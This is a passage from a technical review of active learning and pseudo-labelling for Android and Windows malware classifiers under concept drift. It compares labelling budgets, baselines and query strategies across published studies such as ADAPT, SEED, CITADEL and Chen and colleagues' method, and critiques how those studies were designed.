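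Wrong labels can also change which design looks better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a detector needs new features as software changes. They retrained a neural network every month on the last three months of labelled apps, using either a fixed list of 20,000 features from early 2015 or a new list each time. The two versions performed almost equally until the end of 2021, so keeping one feature list throughout a replay may do less harm than expected. They repeated the comparison with DroidEvolver on apps from 2015 and 2016. F1 was above 0.8 with stored VirusTotal labels, and new features again made almost no difference. With DroidEvolver's own pseudo-labels, F1 was around 0.6 to 0.7 and new features helped, a benefit that an experiment with perfect, instant labels would have missed.

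## What labelling costs and which baselines a strategy must beat

Active learning exists to save analysts' time, so a comparison of strategies should record how much time each one uses. Pendlebury and colleagues describe every response to drift by three quantities. Performance is the AUT of the F1 score, which is roughly the average F1 over the test months. Labelling cost is the number of test samples that people must label for retraining. Quarantine cost is the number of samples the classifier rejects, which people must check by hand.

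Miller and colleagues reportedly estimated that an average company can label 80 samples a day. Amalapuram and colleagues give that figure for a single analyst, so a team of five could label 400. An analyst who labels 80 samples in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each.

### What the first and the last labels buy

Pendlebury and colleagues trained Drebin and MaMaDroid on apps from 2014. They then retrained both every month through 2015 and 2016 on labels chosen by uncertainty sampling. In this table, each gain is the rise in AUT from the row above, per thousand additional labels:

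| Share labelled | Labels in 24 months | AUT, Drebin | Gain per 1,000 | AUT, MaMaDroid | Gain per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | – | 0.317 | – |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.185 | 0.456 | 0.196 |
| 2.5% | 1,788 | 0.738 | 0.028 | 0.509 | 0.049 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.024 | 0.615 | 0.059 |
| 7.5% | 5,387 | 0.793 | 0.006 | 0.641 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.002 | 0.656 | 0.008 |
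| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.002 | 0.674 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 35,988 | 0.817 | −0.0002 | 0.679 | 0.0003 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.0000 | 0.679 | 0.0000 |

The smallest budget is 709 labels, or about 30 a month over the two-year test. At 80 labels a day, this takes nine days, and Drebin gains more than half of the improvement that labelling everything would bring. With 3,589 labels, it gains 85% of that improvement. Labelling everything would take 900 days, longer than the test itself.

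MaMaDroid needs more labels before the benefit of each extra label drops. Its first 709 labels give it 38% of the possible improvement, and further labels still help a fair amount up to the 5% budget. But even with every label, MaMaDroid does worse than Drebin with 709, so switching to Drebin would have helped more than adding 71,000 labels. Kan and colleagues dropped MaMaDroid from the extended study because its performance had levelled off.

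The gains per thousand labels are averages, and some labels are much more useful than others. A label from the first month can improve predictions for the next 23 months, while one from the twenty-third month can improve them for only one month. The labelling cost leaves out the initial training set, which contained more than 50,000 labelled apps.

### What each baseline isolates

Pendlebury and colleagues' comparison does not include random sampling. The rise from 0.577 to 0.708 therefore shows that adding 709 recent labels helps, but not that uncertainty sampling chose them well. Labelling 709 recent apps chosen at random might have produced nearly as large a rise.

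With a random baseline at the same budget, the distance between no updates and full labelling splits into three parts:

$$P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{none}} = (P_{\text{random}} - P_{\text{none}}) + (P_{\text{strategy}} - P_{\text{random}}) + (P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{strategy}})$$

Here $P$ is performance. The no-update baseline is the starting point, and random sampling's gain over it is the value of retraining on fresh labels. The strategy's lead over random sampling is the value of the selection rule. The gap between the strategy and full labelling is the most that a better rule or a larger budget could add, provided that full labelling is the upper limit.

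Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, report all four results for XGBoost, a classifier made of boosted trees. They used both of Chen and colleagues' Android datasets, APIGraph and the newer AndroZoo one, after removing duplicates:

| XGBoost, average F1 | APIGraph | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| 50 random labels a month | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| 50 most uncertain apps a month | 88.7% | 81.3% |
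| Retraining with all true labels | 85.5% | 68.3% |

On APIGraph, fresh labels add 12.7 points and selection adds another 9.5. The split is approximate because Alam and colleagues tuned the settings separately for the experiments with and without a labelling budget.

It's hard to see why, in the last row, 50 labels a month should beat full labelling by 13 points. The reason may be that the active learner keeps every label it acquires, while the update procedure that Alam and colleagues publish combines the original training year with only the current month's data. If the fully labelled classifier followed that procedure, it discarded each month's labels after using them once. Its result would then reflect only the original year and the latest month, and wouldn't be an upper limit on what labelling can achieve.

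Amalapuram and colleagues ran into a similar problem. A-GEM, a method for training on successive batches of data, had every label in every month and performed best on both Android datasets. But on the Windows dataset BODMAS, it did worse than their own method, which had far fewer labels. A full-labelling reference is useful only if it uses the same classifier and retraining procedure as the strategy and differs in the labels alone. Even then, it may not be an exact upper limit. Drebin scored 0.821 with a quarter of the labels and 0.818 with all of them, though a difference of 0.003 could easily be chance.

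The no-update baseline must also be well tuned. Pendlebury and colleagues tuned the share of malware in the training set by training on eight months of 2014 and validating on the other four, which requires no additional labels. Raising the share from 10% to 50% increased MaMaDroid's AUT without updates from 0.317 to 0.527, more than the untuned version reached with 1,788 new labels. Drebin's rose from 0.577 to 0.622 with 25% malware. Tuning both the baseline and the active learner roughly halves the AUT gain from the first 709 labels, from 0.131 to 0.081 for Drebin and from 0.139 to 0.062 for MaMaDroid.

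### Equal budgets with unequal costs

Pendlebury and colleagues set budgets as percentages, while Chen and colleagues set them as monthly counts. With a percentage budget, the number of labels grows with the number of new files. One per cent of Pendlebury and colleagues' apps is 30 a month, but 1% of the 4.5 million malware files that Microsoft blocks every day would be 45,000 labels a day. A fixed count is closer to how a team of analysts works, but the share of apps it covers can vary widely between datasets. In Alam and colleagues' versions of the data, 50 labels cover 1.7% of a month's apps in APIGraph and 4.3% in AndroZoo. The AndroZoo test months contain only about 46 malicious apps each, so a perfect strategy could send all of them to an analyst within that budget.

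For random sampling, the number of labels matters more than the percentage of apps labelled. In the earlier example, 50 random labels had a 22% chance of finding a rare family. That chance would be about the same if the month brought 500,000 apps instead of 5,000 and the family's share stayed the same. Pool size does matter for strategies that rank samples, because a larger pool contains more borderline apps and more near-duplicates to waste labels on. Experimenters should therefore report both the number of labels and the percentage of apps labelled.

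Two strategies with 50 labels each may require different amounts of work from analysts. The contrastive methods of Yang et al. and Chen et al. train on malware families, so analysts have to give a verdict on every sample and also name the family of each malicious one. Suppose a verdict takes six minutes and a family name another four. If 30 of the 50 samples are malware, the batch takes seven hours instead of five. A strategy that needs only verdicts could get 70 labels in those seven hours.

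Difficult samples may also take longer to label. If an analyst needs twelve minutes for a borderline app and six for a typical one, then 50 labels chosen by uncertainty take as much time as 100 random ones, so a fair random baseline would get 100 labels. Experimenters could measure the difference by recording the time analysts spend, but a replay looks up every label instantly and counts each one equally.

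Strategies also differ in how much computation they need. Uncertainty sampling reuses scores the classifier has already produced, whereas expected average precision needed 10,000 training runs for a month of 5,000 apps in the earlier example. Searching for good settings takes further computation. Alam and colleagues gave every method that learns from pseudo-labels 200 random trials per dataset, so that methods with more settings would not get more attempts.

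### Rejected files need analysts too

In Pendlebury and colleagues' experiment, rejection raised Drebin's AUT from 0.577 to 0.717 without any labelling. Active learning achieved slightly less with 709 labels. But rejection also put 10,283 apps in quarantine, about 14% of the total, and checking them at 80 a day would take 129 days. Active learning reached 0.796 with 7,189 labels, so it did better with less work, at least if checking a quarantined app takes as long as labelling one. The score with rejection also leaves out the quarantined apps, while the active learning score covers every app.

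Rejection can even lower the score. Pendlebury and colleagues set the confidence cut-off at the third quartile of the values for known wrong predictions, so that three quarters of those mistakes would be rejected. With this rule, MaMaDroid rejected 3,595 apps and its AUT fell from 0.317 to 0.280. This can happen when the classifier is less confident about the malware it catches than about the malware it misses. MaMaDroid's average recall was 0.20 and its precision 0.77. In a hypothetical month at those rates, it would catch 20 of 100 malicious apps and raise 6 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.32. If it then rejected 5 of the apps it caught, 10 of those it missed and 2 of the false alarms, the F1 of the remaining apps would be 0.29. Most of the missed malware would remain because the classifier had labelled it harmless with high confidence.

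With the tuned training set, rejection raised MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.527 to 0.683 but quarantined 24,390 apps, a third of the total. Active learning reached an AUT of 0.680 with 3,589 labels.

The main difference is that rejection protects users sooner, while labelling can reduce the work later. Suppose 100 apps from a new malware family arrive each month, and the classifier has low confidence in its predictions for all of them. Rejection stops all 100 and gives the analysts 100 apps to check every month. If analysts label five of the apps instead, most of the other 95 may get through in the first month, but the retrained classifier may recognise the family from then on. In Pendlebury and colleagues' test, both classifiers rejected more apps in the second year than in the first, as one would expect of classifiers that are never retrained. A company can get both benefits by adding the analysts'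 verdicts on quarantined apps to the training set.

### Pseudo-labels and self-poisoning

Pseudo-labels require no analyst time, which makes them an obvious alternative to active learning. They can work if the data change slowly. Alam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that rotate a little at each step. By the last step, the original classifier gets most of the points wrong. A classifier that labels the points at each step and retrains on those labels can follow the rotation, because it still labels each new set mostly correctly.

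The classifier may not get this chance with a new malware family. If it scores the family at 0.2 and adds it to the training data as goodware, the next variant may score 0.1. This is self-poisoning, the problem behind DroidEvolver's late decline in the test described earlier. According to Alam and colleagues, DroidEvolver's performance also dropped suddenly and severely in a 2021 re-examination once the data had a realistic share of malware. The same study introduced an improved version, DroidEvolver++, which takes pseudo-labels from five linear models and uses a buffer of recent apps to judge when a model is out of date. It still deteriorated quickly without human labels.

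Alam and colleagues compared DroidEvolver++ with three ordinary classifiers that were never updated, using five datasets. On four of the five, DroidEvolver++ had a lower F1 than the worst of the three. On the AndroZoo data, it wrongly flagged 7.8% of goodware, while each of the others wrongly flagged less than 0.7%. Evaluations need a baseline that is never updated, because without one they can't show whether updating a classifier did more harm than leaving it alone.

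### How ADAPT chooses its own labels

ADAPT is Alam and colleagues' attempt to make pseudo-labels safer. It starts from the observation that classifiers lose confidence in malware faster than in goodware. A single high threshold would therefore leave out most of the drifted malware, which is what the classifier most needs to learn. ADAPT uses one threshold for each class and adjusts it every month:

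$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the class's base threshold, $\mu$ is the classifier's average confidence in the new samples it assigns to that class, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the threshold follows that average. If $\tau$ is 0.70, $\mu$ is 0.80 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, an app needs a malware score above 0.75 to become a malware example. On APIGraph, the best base thresholds were between 0.63 and 0.70 for malware and between 0.96 and 0.98 for goodware.

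ADAPT then creates artificial training examples in two ways. It replaces some features of a sample with values from other samples of the same class, keeping the result only if the current model still predicts the same label. It also blends pairs of samples and their labels (mixup), which makes the classifier less overconfident. Finally, it retrains on the original data, the pseudo-labelled samples and the artificial ones. These additions lengthen training but do not slow down the finished classifier.

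This table gives the average F1 on the two Android datasets:

| Classifier | APIGraph, no update | APIGraph, ADAPT | AndroZoo, no update | AndroZoo, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 46.8% | 67.2% | 33.2% | 49.8% |
| XGBoost | 66.5% | 73.2% | 44.9% | 57.1% |
| Neural network | 57.0% | 76.8% | 40.9% | 50.5% |

The gains are large for a method that needs no new labels. But on two Windows datasets and one PDF dataset, where the old classifiers still worked well, ADAPT improved performance by at most 1.2 points and sometimes reduced it slightly.

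However, ADAPT saves little labelling work. XGBoost with 50 random labels a month reached 79.2% on APIGraph and 62.5% on AndroZoo, higher than any classifier with ADAPT alone. By the usual estimate, 50 labels take less than a day to produce. ADAPT therefore makes most sense where labels arrive late or no analyst is available.

ADAPT doesn't prevent self-poisoning either, where a model trains on its own wrong labels. If an app from a new malware family gets a malware score of 0.02, the model labels it goodware with a confidence of 0.98. This is above XGBoost's base threshold of 0.97 for goodware, so the app can enter the training set with the wrong label. The opposite mistake is more common, because the threshold for malware is low and some goodware enters the training set as malware. On APIGraph, this problem grew after about four years. XGBoost's false positive rate averaged 2.3% with ADAPT,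 against 1.0% without updates.

ADAPT also uses more labels than its description suggests. Alam and colleagues chose its settings using fully labelled apps from the six months after the training year, 15,215 of them in APIGraph. At 50 labels a month, analysts would need 25 years to label that many. The researchers used the same months to choose settings for the no-update classifiers, but did not train those classifiers on them. A company that had those labels would surely train on them, so a classifier trained on all 18 months would be a stronger baseline.

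Pseudo-labels can also supplement active learning. Analysts label the 50 most uncertain apps, and ADAPT labels those the classifier is confident about. This raised XGBoost's F1 from 88.7% to 89.4% on APIGraph and from 81.3% to 81.7% on AndroZoo. The small rise on APIGraph reflects a large drop in the false negative rate, from 15.8% to 9.6%, and an increase in the false positive rate, from 0.36% to 0.79%. In an average month, the classifier caught about 13 more malicious apps and raised about 11 more false alarms. Whether adding pseudo-labels is better depends on how serious a false alarm is compared with a missed malicious app, which F1 doesn't measure.

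### Saving on the initial labels: SEED

Most active learning experiments begin with a fully labelled training set and economise only on the labels that come later. SEED, the method of Amalapuram and colleagues, starts with labels for 20% of the initial training samples. For each unlabelled sample, it looks for a similar labelled one in the network's embedding. If there is one close enough, training pushes the network to give both samples the same prediction, using the loss

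$$-\log\,\langle p(x_u),\, p(x_l)\rangle$$

where $p(x_u)$ and $p(x_l)$ are the class probabilities of the unlabelled and the labelled sample, and the brackets stand for their dot product. If the labelled sample has probabilities of 0.1 for goodware and 0.9 for malware, and the unlabelled one has 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.87. It falls to 0.20 if the unlabelled sample's probabilities come to match. Samples without a close match play no part in this step.

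Amalapuram and colleagues distinguish this from pseudo-labelling because the classifier never assigns a label. The risk is similar, though, because if malware closely resembles a labelled harmless program, SEED will train the network to treat it as harmless.

In later months, analysts label a fixed number of samples, half chosen because they are close to known goodware and half because they are close to known malware. Strategies such as CoreSet instead select distant samples. Amalapuram and colleagues had tried choosing the farthest samples, but most were goodware, and the classifier became biased. This result is consistent with the earlier concern that selecting by distance turns up unusual files more readily than dangerous ones.

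They compared SEED with Chen and colleagues' method at 100 labels a month. The figures are the area under the precision-recall curve for malware, averaged over the later months:

| Dataset | Chen and colleagues, all initial labels | Chen and colleagues, 20% of them | SEED, 20% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS (Windows) | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |
| AndroZoo | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |
| APIGraph | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.930 |

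When both methods get few initial labels, SEED clearly leads on BODMAS and AndroZoo but trails on APIGraph. Amalapuram and colleagues attribute the APIGraph result to the dataset's features, which group API calls with similar meanings, making related malware look alike, as contrastive training requires. Each figure averages only three runs. One comparison at a different budget is also suspect because the AndroZoo results for Chen and colleagues' method with 20% of the labels are identical to the last digit at 100 and 200 labels a month, which looks like a copying error.

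Labelling less of the initial training data saves many more labels than a query strategy could save later. In the AndroZoo experiment, the training part of the first year contains about 23,000 apps. Labelling a fifth of them instead of all saves roughly 18,700 labels, while a budget of 100 a month uses 2,400 over the following two years. Pendlebury and colleagues' labelling cost would include only the 2,400. On BODMAS, more monthly labels hardly helped SEED. It scored 0.793 with 50 a month and 0.810 with 250, but scored below 0.793 with 150 and 200.

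### Retraining less often

Pendlebury and colleagues' comparison assumes monthly retraining for every active learning result but doesn't count the resources this takes. A drift detector could reduce the resources needed by starting retraining only when the data have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with retraining at regular intervals and with never retraining.

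One experiment used the five largest families in a collection of Android malware and trained classifiers to tell one family from another. The samples of one family arrived in date order in batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing. The other family was represented by the same 50 old samples throughout. The regular schedule trained a new classifier on every batch, while drift-triggered retraining kept the existing classifier until a detector reported a change.

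None of the three detectors needs labels. The best of them overall draws a boundary around most of a batch and counts the samples outside it. If 5 of 50 samples are outside in one batch and 15 in the next, the ratio of outsiders to insiders rises from 0.11 to 0.43, and the detector reports drift if the change exceeds a threshold. The other two compare how well successive batches form clusters, or test statistically whether two batches come from the same distribution. The results for a neural network were:

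| Retraining | Accuracy | Training runs saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | – |
| Every batch | 96.7% | 0% |
| Triggered by the boundary detector | 94.9% | about 65% |
| Triggered by clustering | 94.8% | about 58% |
| Triggered by the statistical test | 93.8% | about 69% |

The comparison lacks a classifier that retrains on every third batch regardless of drift. Without that classifier's accuracy, we can't tell whether the drift detector picks good times to retrain. The detector's 65% reduction in training runs seems worth the loss of less than two points of accuracy, but the fixed schedule would save about as many runs. Pendlebury and colleagues' table has the same gap for choosing samples, because it has no row for random selection.

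The accuracies are also optimistic. Because each batch had so few samples, Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test samples, and they acknowledge that the results are an upper limit. They also picked the detectors' thresholds from those with the best trade-offs on the same tests, which a company couldn't do in advance. Since the task was to tell two malware families apart, the experiment provides little evidence about detecting malware among legitimate apps.

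They measured savings in training runs, not labels. In their setup, fewer training runs also mean fewer labels, because each classifier trains on a single batch of the changing family and nobody needs to label the batches in between. In the usual monthly loop, analysts may keep labelling while the classifier stays the same, in which case a drift detector saves only computing time. To save analysts' time as well, a company would have to stop labelling until the detector detects drift, and rely on it to detect new malware that looks like goodware.

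## Separating the query strategy from the classifier

New active learning methods usually come as whole systems. Chen and colleagues introduced a query strategy, the pseudo loss, together with a new classifier and a different way of updating it each month. They compared this system with older classifiers that used older strategies, and it missed less malware with the same number of labels. That result may be enough for a company choosing a system to install, but a researcher who wants to add the pseudo loss to another classifier needs to know how much the query strategy contributed, because a better classifier would also have missed less malware, however it had chosen its labels.

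### A crossed design

The remedy is to run every classifier with every query strategy. Let $F(c, q)$ be the average F1 of classifier $c$ with strategy $q$ on the same data with the same budget. For an old classifier $A$ and a new one $B$, and an old strategy $u$ and a new one $p$, the total gain splits into

$$F(B,p) - F(A,u) = \bigl[F(B,u) - F(A,u)\bigr] + \bigl[F(B,p) - F(B,u)\bigr]$$

The left bracket is the gain from the classifier and the right one the gain from the strategy. These gains can depend on whether the classifier or the strategy changes first. Suppose the old pair has an F1 of 80%, the new classifier alone brings it to 84%, the new strategy alone to 81%, and both together to 90%. The new strategy adds six points with the new classifier but only one with the old, so a paper that reports only three of the four results can mislead readers about the strategy's effect. Adding a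 choice between two update schedules doubles the number of runs to eight.

Crossing doesn't separate everything, because a strategy such as uncertainty sampling uses the classifier's own scores and so picks different apps for each classifier. Researchers could test this by training one system on the labeled apps that the other requested each month. The ransomware family Mecor, which only Chen and colleagues' system sent to the analysts, would be a good test case. If the linear classifier recovered after training on the Mecor labels, the problem would be its query strategy, and otherwise it would be the classifier itself.

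### What the pseudo loss contributes

Chen and colleagues used two Android datasets, both about 10% malware. APIGraph has about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018, and they tested on the last 66 months. The AndroZoo dataset has about 100,000 apps, and there they trained on 2019, tuned on the first half of 2020 and tested on the following 18 months. They chose every method's settings with a budget of 50 labels a month and kept those settings for the larger budgets.

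The main comparison was with combinations of classifier and strategy from earlier papers. They also built stronger competitors by mixing earlier strategies with their own ideas, for example by running Transcendent's credibility ranking on the embeddings of their new encoder. This table gives the average F1 of the best competitor of each kind:

| Labels per month | APIGraph: published | APIGraph: improved | APIGraph: new method | AndroZoo: published | AndroZoo: improved | AndroZoo: new method |
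|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.7% | 87.6% | 89.2% | 63.4% | 68.6% | 79.9% |
| 100 | 88.4% | 88.4% | 90.4% | 68.3% | 75.0% | 80.1% |
| 200 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 92.7% | 70.2% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| 400 | 89.3% | 91.5% | 93.5% | 76.8% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

With 200 labels a month on APIGraph, the new method lowered the false negative rate from 14.1% to 9.4% and the false positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%. On AndroZoo, with the same number of labels, it beat the published methods by ten points, but the best improved competitor did almost as well.

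For one budget on one dataset, Chen and colleagues also report some of the cells of a crossed design:

| Classifier | Query strategy | FNR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Uncertainty | 14.07% | 0.86% | 88.47% |
| New | Uncertainty | 11.87% | 0.45% | 91.47% |
| New | Credibility | 12.27% | 0.53% | 90.99% |
| New, trained without the family hierarchy | Pseudo loss | 11.01% | 0.53% | 91.56% |
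| New | Pseudo loss | 9.42% | 0.48% | 92.72% |

Of the 4.25-point gain in F1, 3.00 points come from replacing the linear classifier and 1.25 from replacing uncertainty sampling with the pseudo loss. The query strategy accounts for a larger share of the improvement in the false negative rate, which falls by 2.20 points with the new classifier and by another 2.45 with the pseudo loss. The shares differ because the new classifier also halves the false alarms, which raises F1, while the pseudo loss leaves them about the same.

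The pseudo loss therefore seems to help, at least on APIGraph with 200 labels a month. Chen and colleagues report no result for the linear classifier with the pseudo loss. That combination would need a separate encoder to choose which samples to label, so how the classifier and the pseudo loss interact is unknown. They also did not repeat the test on AndroZoo, where the new method's lead is much larger and explaining it matters more.

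### The eightfold saving

Chen and colleagues also report how many labels their method saves. On APIGraph, it reached an F1 of 89% with 50 labels a month, while the best published competitor needed 400.

This ratio depends heavily on the target F1, because the linear classifier improves very slowly with more labels, from 87.7% with 50 to 89.0% with 400. It needs 200 labels to reach 88.4% but only 100 to reach 88%, so the saving drops from fourfold to twofold. The new method might have reached 88% with fewer than 50 labels, but nobody tested this.

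The label saving also depends on the competitor. The eightfold claim compares the new method with a plain neural network that is retrained from scratch every month. Three of the improved competitors pass 89% with 200 labels, so the saving over them is at most fourfold. On AndroZoo, the new method with 50 labels beats every published competitor with 400, a saving of more than eightfold, but an improved competitor matches it with 200.

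None of these ratios measures the effect of the query strategy alone. Isolating that effect requires comparing the two strategies on the new classifier. There, uncertainty sampling reached 91.47% with 200 labels, while the pseudo loss reached 90.42% with 100 labels and 92.72% with 200. Linear interpolation suggests that the pseudo loss would match uncertainty sampling with about 146 labels, a saving of roughly a quarter. Although this estimate relies on single runs and a rough interpolation, it is far below seven eighths.

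### Warm start and cold start

The new method continues training from last month's weights (a warm start), whereas the published competitors train a new model every month (a cold start). Chen and colleagues recommend warm starts for neural networks because new labels are so few. The first 200 labels make up less than 1% of the training set, and each newly labeled app has no more influence on a network trained from scratch than any other app. A network that starts from the old weights already fits the old apps, so the new apps have larger losses and produce most of the changes to the weights.

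The choice of starting weights makes little difference for a linear classifier, because its training loss has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any start if it runs long enough. An experiment therefore can't meaningfully vary the update schedule for every classifier.

Chen and colleagues ran two kinds of network with both schedules. One used uncertainty sampling and the other used CADE's distance score. The table shows how many points of F1 the warm start added:

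| Labels per month | Uncertainty, APIGraph | Uncertainty, AndroZoo | CADE, APIGraph | CADE, AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +1.1 | +3.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| 100 | +1.9 | −1.2 | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| 200 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| 400 | 0.0 | +1.8 | +1.5 | −9.9 |

The warm start did better in 11 of the 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. This is weaker support than the recommendation suggests, and the two extreme values are hard to explain except by chance or unstable training. The CADE network on AndroZoo got worse when its budget doubled from 50 to 100 labels with a cold start, and from 200 to 400 with a warm start. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much a different random seed would change these results.

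They also don't report a cold-started version of their own method, so the 3.00 points credited to the new classifier above include whatever the warm start contributed. A warm start also brings more training overall. On APIGraph, the new method trained for 250 epochs at the beginning and another 100 every month, while the cold-started network trained for 50 epochs and was then discarded.

### Eight strategies on the same classifier

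Minnei and colleagues took the opposite approach and varied only the strategy. They ran eight strategies with the same features, starting data and number of labels, and set the decision threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%. Their Android data came from ELSA, a European research project that organised a malware detection competition, and arrived in quarterly batches. Their Windows data came from EMBER, a public set of features from Windows programs, of which they used 1.5 million in monthly batches. The table gives the average recall:

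| Strategy | ELSA, linear, 1% labelled | ELSA, random forest, 1% | EMBER, random forest, 1% | EMBER, random forest, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 74.9% | 71.9% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Random | 72.9% | 71.6% | 67.0% | 79.0% |
| Entropy | 76.0% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 85.5% |
| Least confidence | 76.0% | 72.3% | 59.8% | 84.2% |
| Margin | 76.0% | 69.5% | 58.9% | 84.2% |
| CoreSet | 74.8% | 69.1% | 55.7% | 73.2% |
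| CLUE | 78.1% | 75.2% | 61.7% | 80.7% |
| BADGE | 78.6% | 74.4% | 69.0% | 84.8% |
| Expected average precision | 77.9% | 73.3% | – | – |
| Full labelling | 82.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

On EMBER, random sampling beats entropy sampling by 7.6 points when analysts label 1% of the programs, and loses by 6.5 points when they label 10%. Testing only one of these budgets would have led to the wrong conclusion that one strategy is clearly better in general.

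The starting data may explain the reversal. The EMBER classifier began with a single month of labels, so its scores were probably a poor guide to which new samples would improve it most. The ELSA classifiers began with three years of apps, and uncertainty sampling did better than random sampling even with 1% labelled, at least with the linear classifier. Minnei and colleagues also joined two releases of EMBER that had been collected differently, which added an abrupt change to the gradual drift.

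BADGE is the best strategy on EMBER with 1%, 2% and 5% labelled, and on ELSA with the linear classifier at 1%. CLUE is slightly ahead with the random forest. BADGE needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so Minnei and colleagues used a linear classifier to calculate them. In BADGE's random forest results, the linear classifier therefore chooses which samples to label, and the random forest learns from them. Even when every strategy is tested with the same classifier, some strategies can depend on a second model.

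The strategies that did worse than no update on ELSA at 1% were random sampling, CoreSet and, with the random forest, margin sampling. *A Comparative Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Android Malware Detection* (Manca, Minnei and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison by several of the same researchers, shows why the measure matters. It used the same data and the same kind of linear classifier with its ordinary threshold. Random sampling at 1% raised recall from 66.7% to 68.4% but lowered precision from 94.9% to 92.2%. The classifier was flagging more apps without getting better at telling malware from benign apps, which doesn't count as an improvement when the false positive rate is fixed.

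### An accidental check on noise

With two classes, least confidence, margin and entropy rank samples identically except for ties, so their three random forest rows are effectively three runs of one strategy. The differences between those rows give a rough idea of how much a result varies by chance.

On ELSA with 1% labelled, recall ranges from 69.5% to 72.5% across three runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The difference between two single runs would therefore have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. CLUE's lead of 0.8 points over BADGE is well within that noise, and even its lead of 3.3 points over no update could be noise. With 10% labelled, the range shrinks to 0.2 points. On EMBER, the range is never more than 1.3 points, so the reversal between random and entropy sampling is very unlikely to be noise.

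Three runs are too few to measure noise well. In Manca and colleagues' experiments, the same three rules with a random forest had almost equal recall with 1% of the data labelled, but differed by 4.8 points with 2% labelled. Neither they nor Minnei and colleagues report deliberately repeating runs.

The dates that Minnei and colleagues give for their ELSA training and test apps also overlap by two years. They date the 75,000 training apps from 2017 to 2021 and the 137,500 test apps from January 2020 to June 2022, which would break the rule that training apps must be older than test apps. This is probably a misprint. ELSA and Manca and colleagues both date the 75,000 training apps from January 2017 to December 2019. Manca and colleagues also count 62,500 test apps and give 137,500 as the total for training and testing together.

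### CITADEL

Haque and colleagues changed nearly everything in CITADEL, but they also ran the most useful test of strategies on a single classifier. CITADEL starts with labels for 40% of the initial apps. It makes two copies of each unlabelled app, one with about 1% of the features flipped and one with about 5% flipped. If the classifier is at least 95% confident in its prediction for the first copy, that prediction becomes the training label for the second. A contrastive loss pulls apps of the same class together, and the query strategy adds up margin, confidence and distance. Each month, training continues from the previous weights.

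With 400 labels a month, Haque and colleagues kept the classifier and replaced the query strategy:

| Query strategy | F1, APIGraph | F1, LAMDA |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 67.2% | 30.9% |
| Random | 79.9% | 36.1% |
| Confidence below 75% | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| Distance from labelled apps | 92.1% | 75.3% |
| Margin | 92.3% | 75.7% |
| All three signals | 93.0% | 77.0% |
| All three signals, with the contrastive loss | 93.5% | 77.7% |

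Replacing random sampling with margin sampling adds 12.4 points on APIGraph, and replacing margin sampling with the combined score adds another 0.7. The first gain agrees with the EMBER result that uncertainty sampling beats random sampling at larger budgets, since 400 labels are about 10% of a month's apps. Together, the gains suggest that most of the benefit comes from using any reasonable signal, and that the choice of signal makes a difference of a point or less.

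The low-confidence row should nearly match the margin row, because confidence and margin give the same ranking when there are two classes, but the results are seven points apart. The 75% cut-off may be responsible. If fewer than 400 apps fall below it, some of the budget goes unused, and if more do, the program may choose among them in some other way. In either case, the comparison is no longer between two rankings with equal budgets. Because confidence and margin are equivalent here, the combined score counts uncertainty twice and distance once.

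In the main comparison with other systems, the classifier, the training method, the use of unlabelled apps and the query strategy all differ. Haque and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' method again, five times, and report much lower results on the AndroZoo dataset than the original paper:

| Labels per month | Chen and colleagues, published | Chen and colleagues, run again | CITADEL |
|---|---|---|---|
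| 50 | 79.9% | 69.5% ± 2.2 | 72.7% ± 1.0 |
| 100 | 80.1% | 70.7% ± 0.7 | 75.7% ± 2.1 |
| 200 | 80.5% | 73.6% ± 1.3 | 76.1% ± 0.4 |
| 400 | 85.8% | 75.5% ± 1.6 | 82.7% ± 2.6 |

CITADEL scores above the new runs but below the published figures at every budget. Random variation can't explain a gap of ten points when the standard deviation between runs is about two. Haque and colleagues say they kept all samples from the tuning months out of retraining, which they consider fairer. But those months come before the test, so a deployed system could have used the labels from them. When Liu and colleagues reran the public code in their study of near-identical apps, they got between 79.3% and 84.2%, close to the original results. On APIGraph, the new runs are at most 1.1 points below the published results.

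So the two teams probably ran different experiments under the same name. CITADEL's lead holds if every method in the table followed the stricter rule, but comparing its 82.7% with the published 85.8% would not reliably show progress or decline.

CITADEL leads Chen and colleagues' method by 35 points on LAMDA, but this gap is very weak evidence about query strategies. From 2017 on, the older method missed no malware but flagged most of the goodware. In 2025, it raised 8,928 false alarms on 8,933 apps. The linear classifier and the boosted trees also flagged about nine tenths of goodware on average. Because three such different classifiers failed in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the mix of classes in the training data, than their query strategies.

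### DRMD

McFadden and colleagues first tested DRMD as an ordinary classifier, without its option to reject apps. DRMD learns by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct decision and a penalty for each wrong one. They compared it with Drebin, DeepDrebin and a supervised network with the same layers as DRMD. All the classifiers used uncertainty sampling with the same budgets, so the comparison varies the classifier but not the query strategy.

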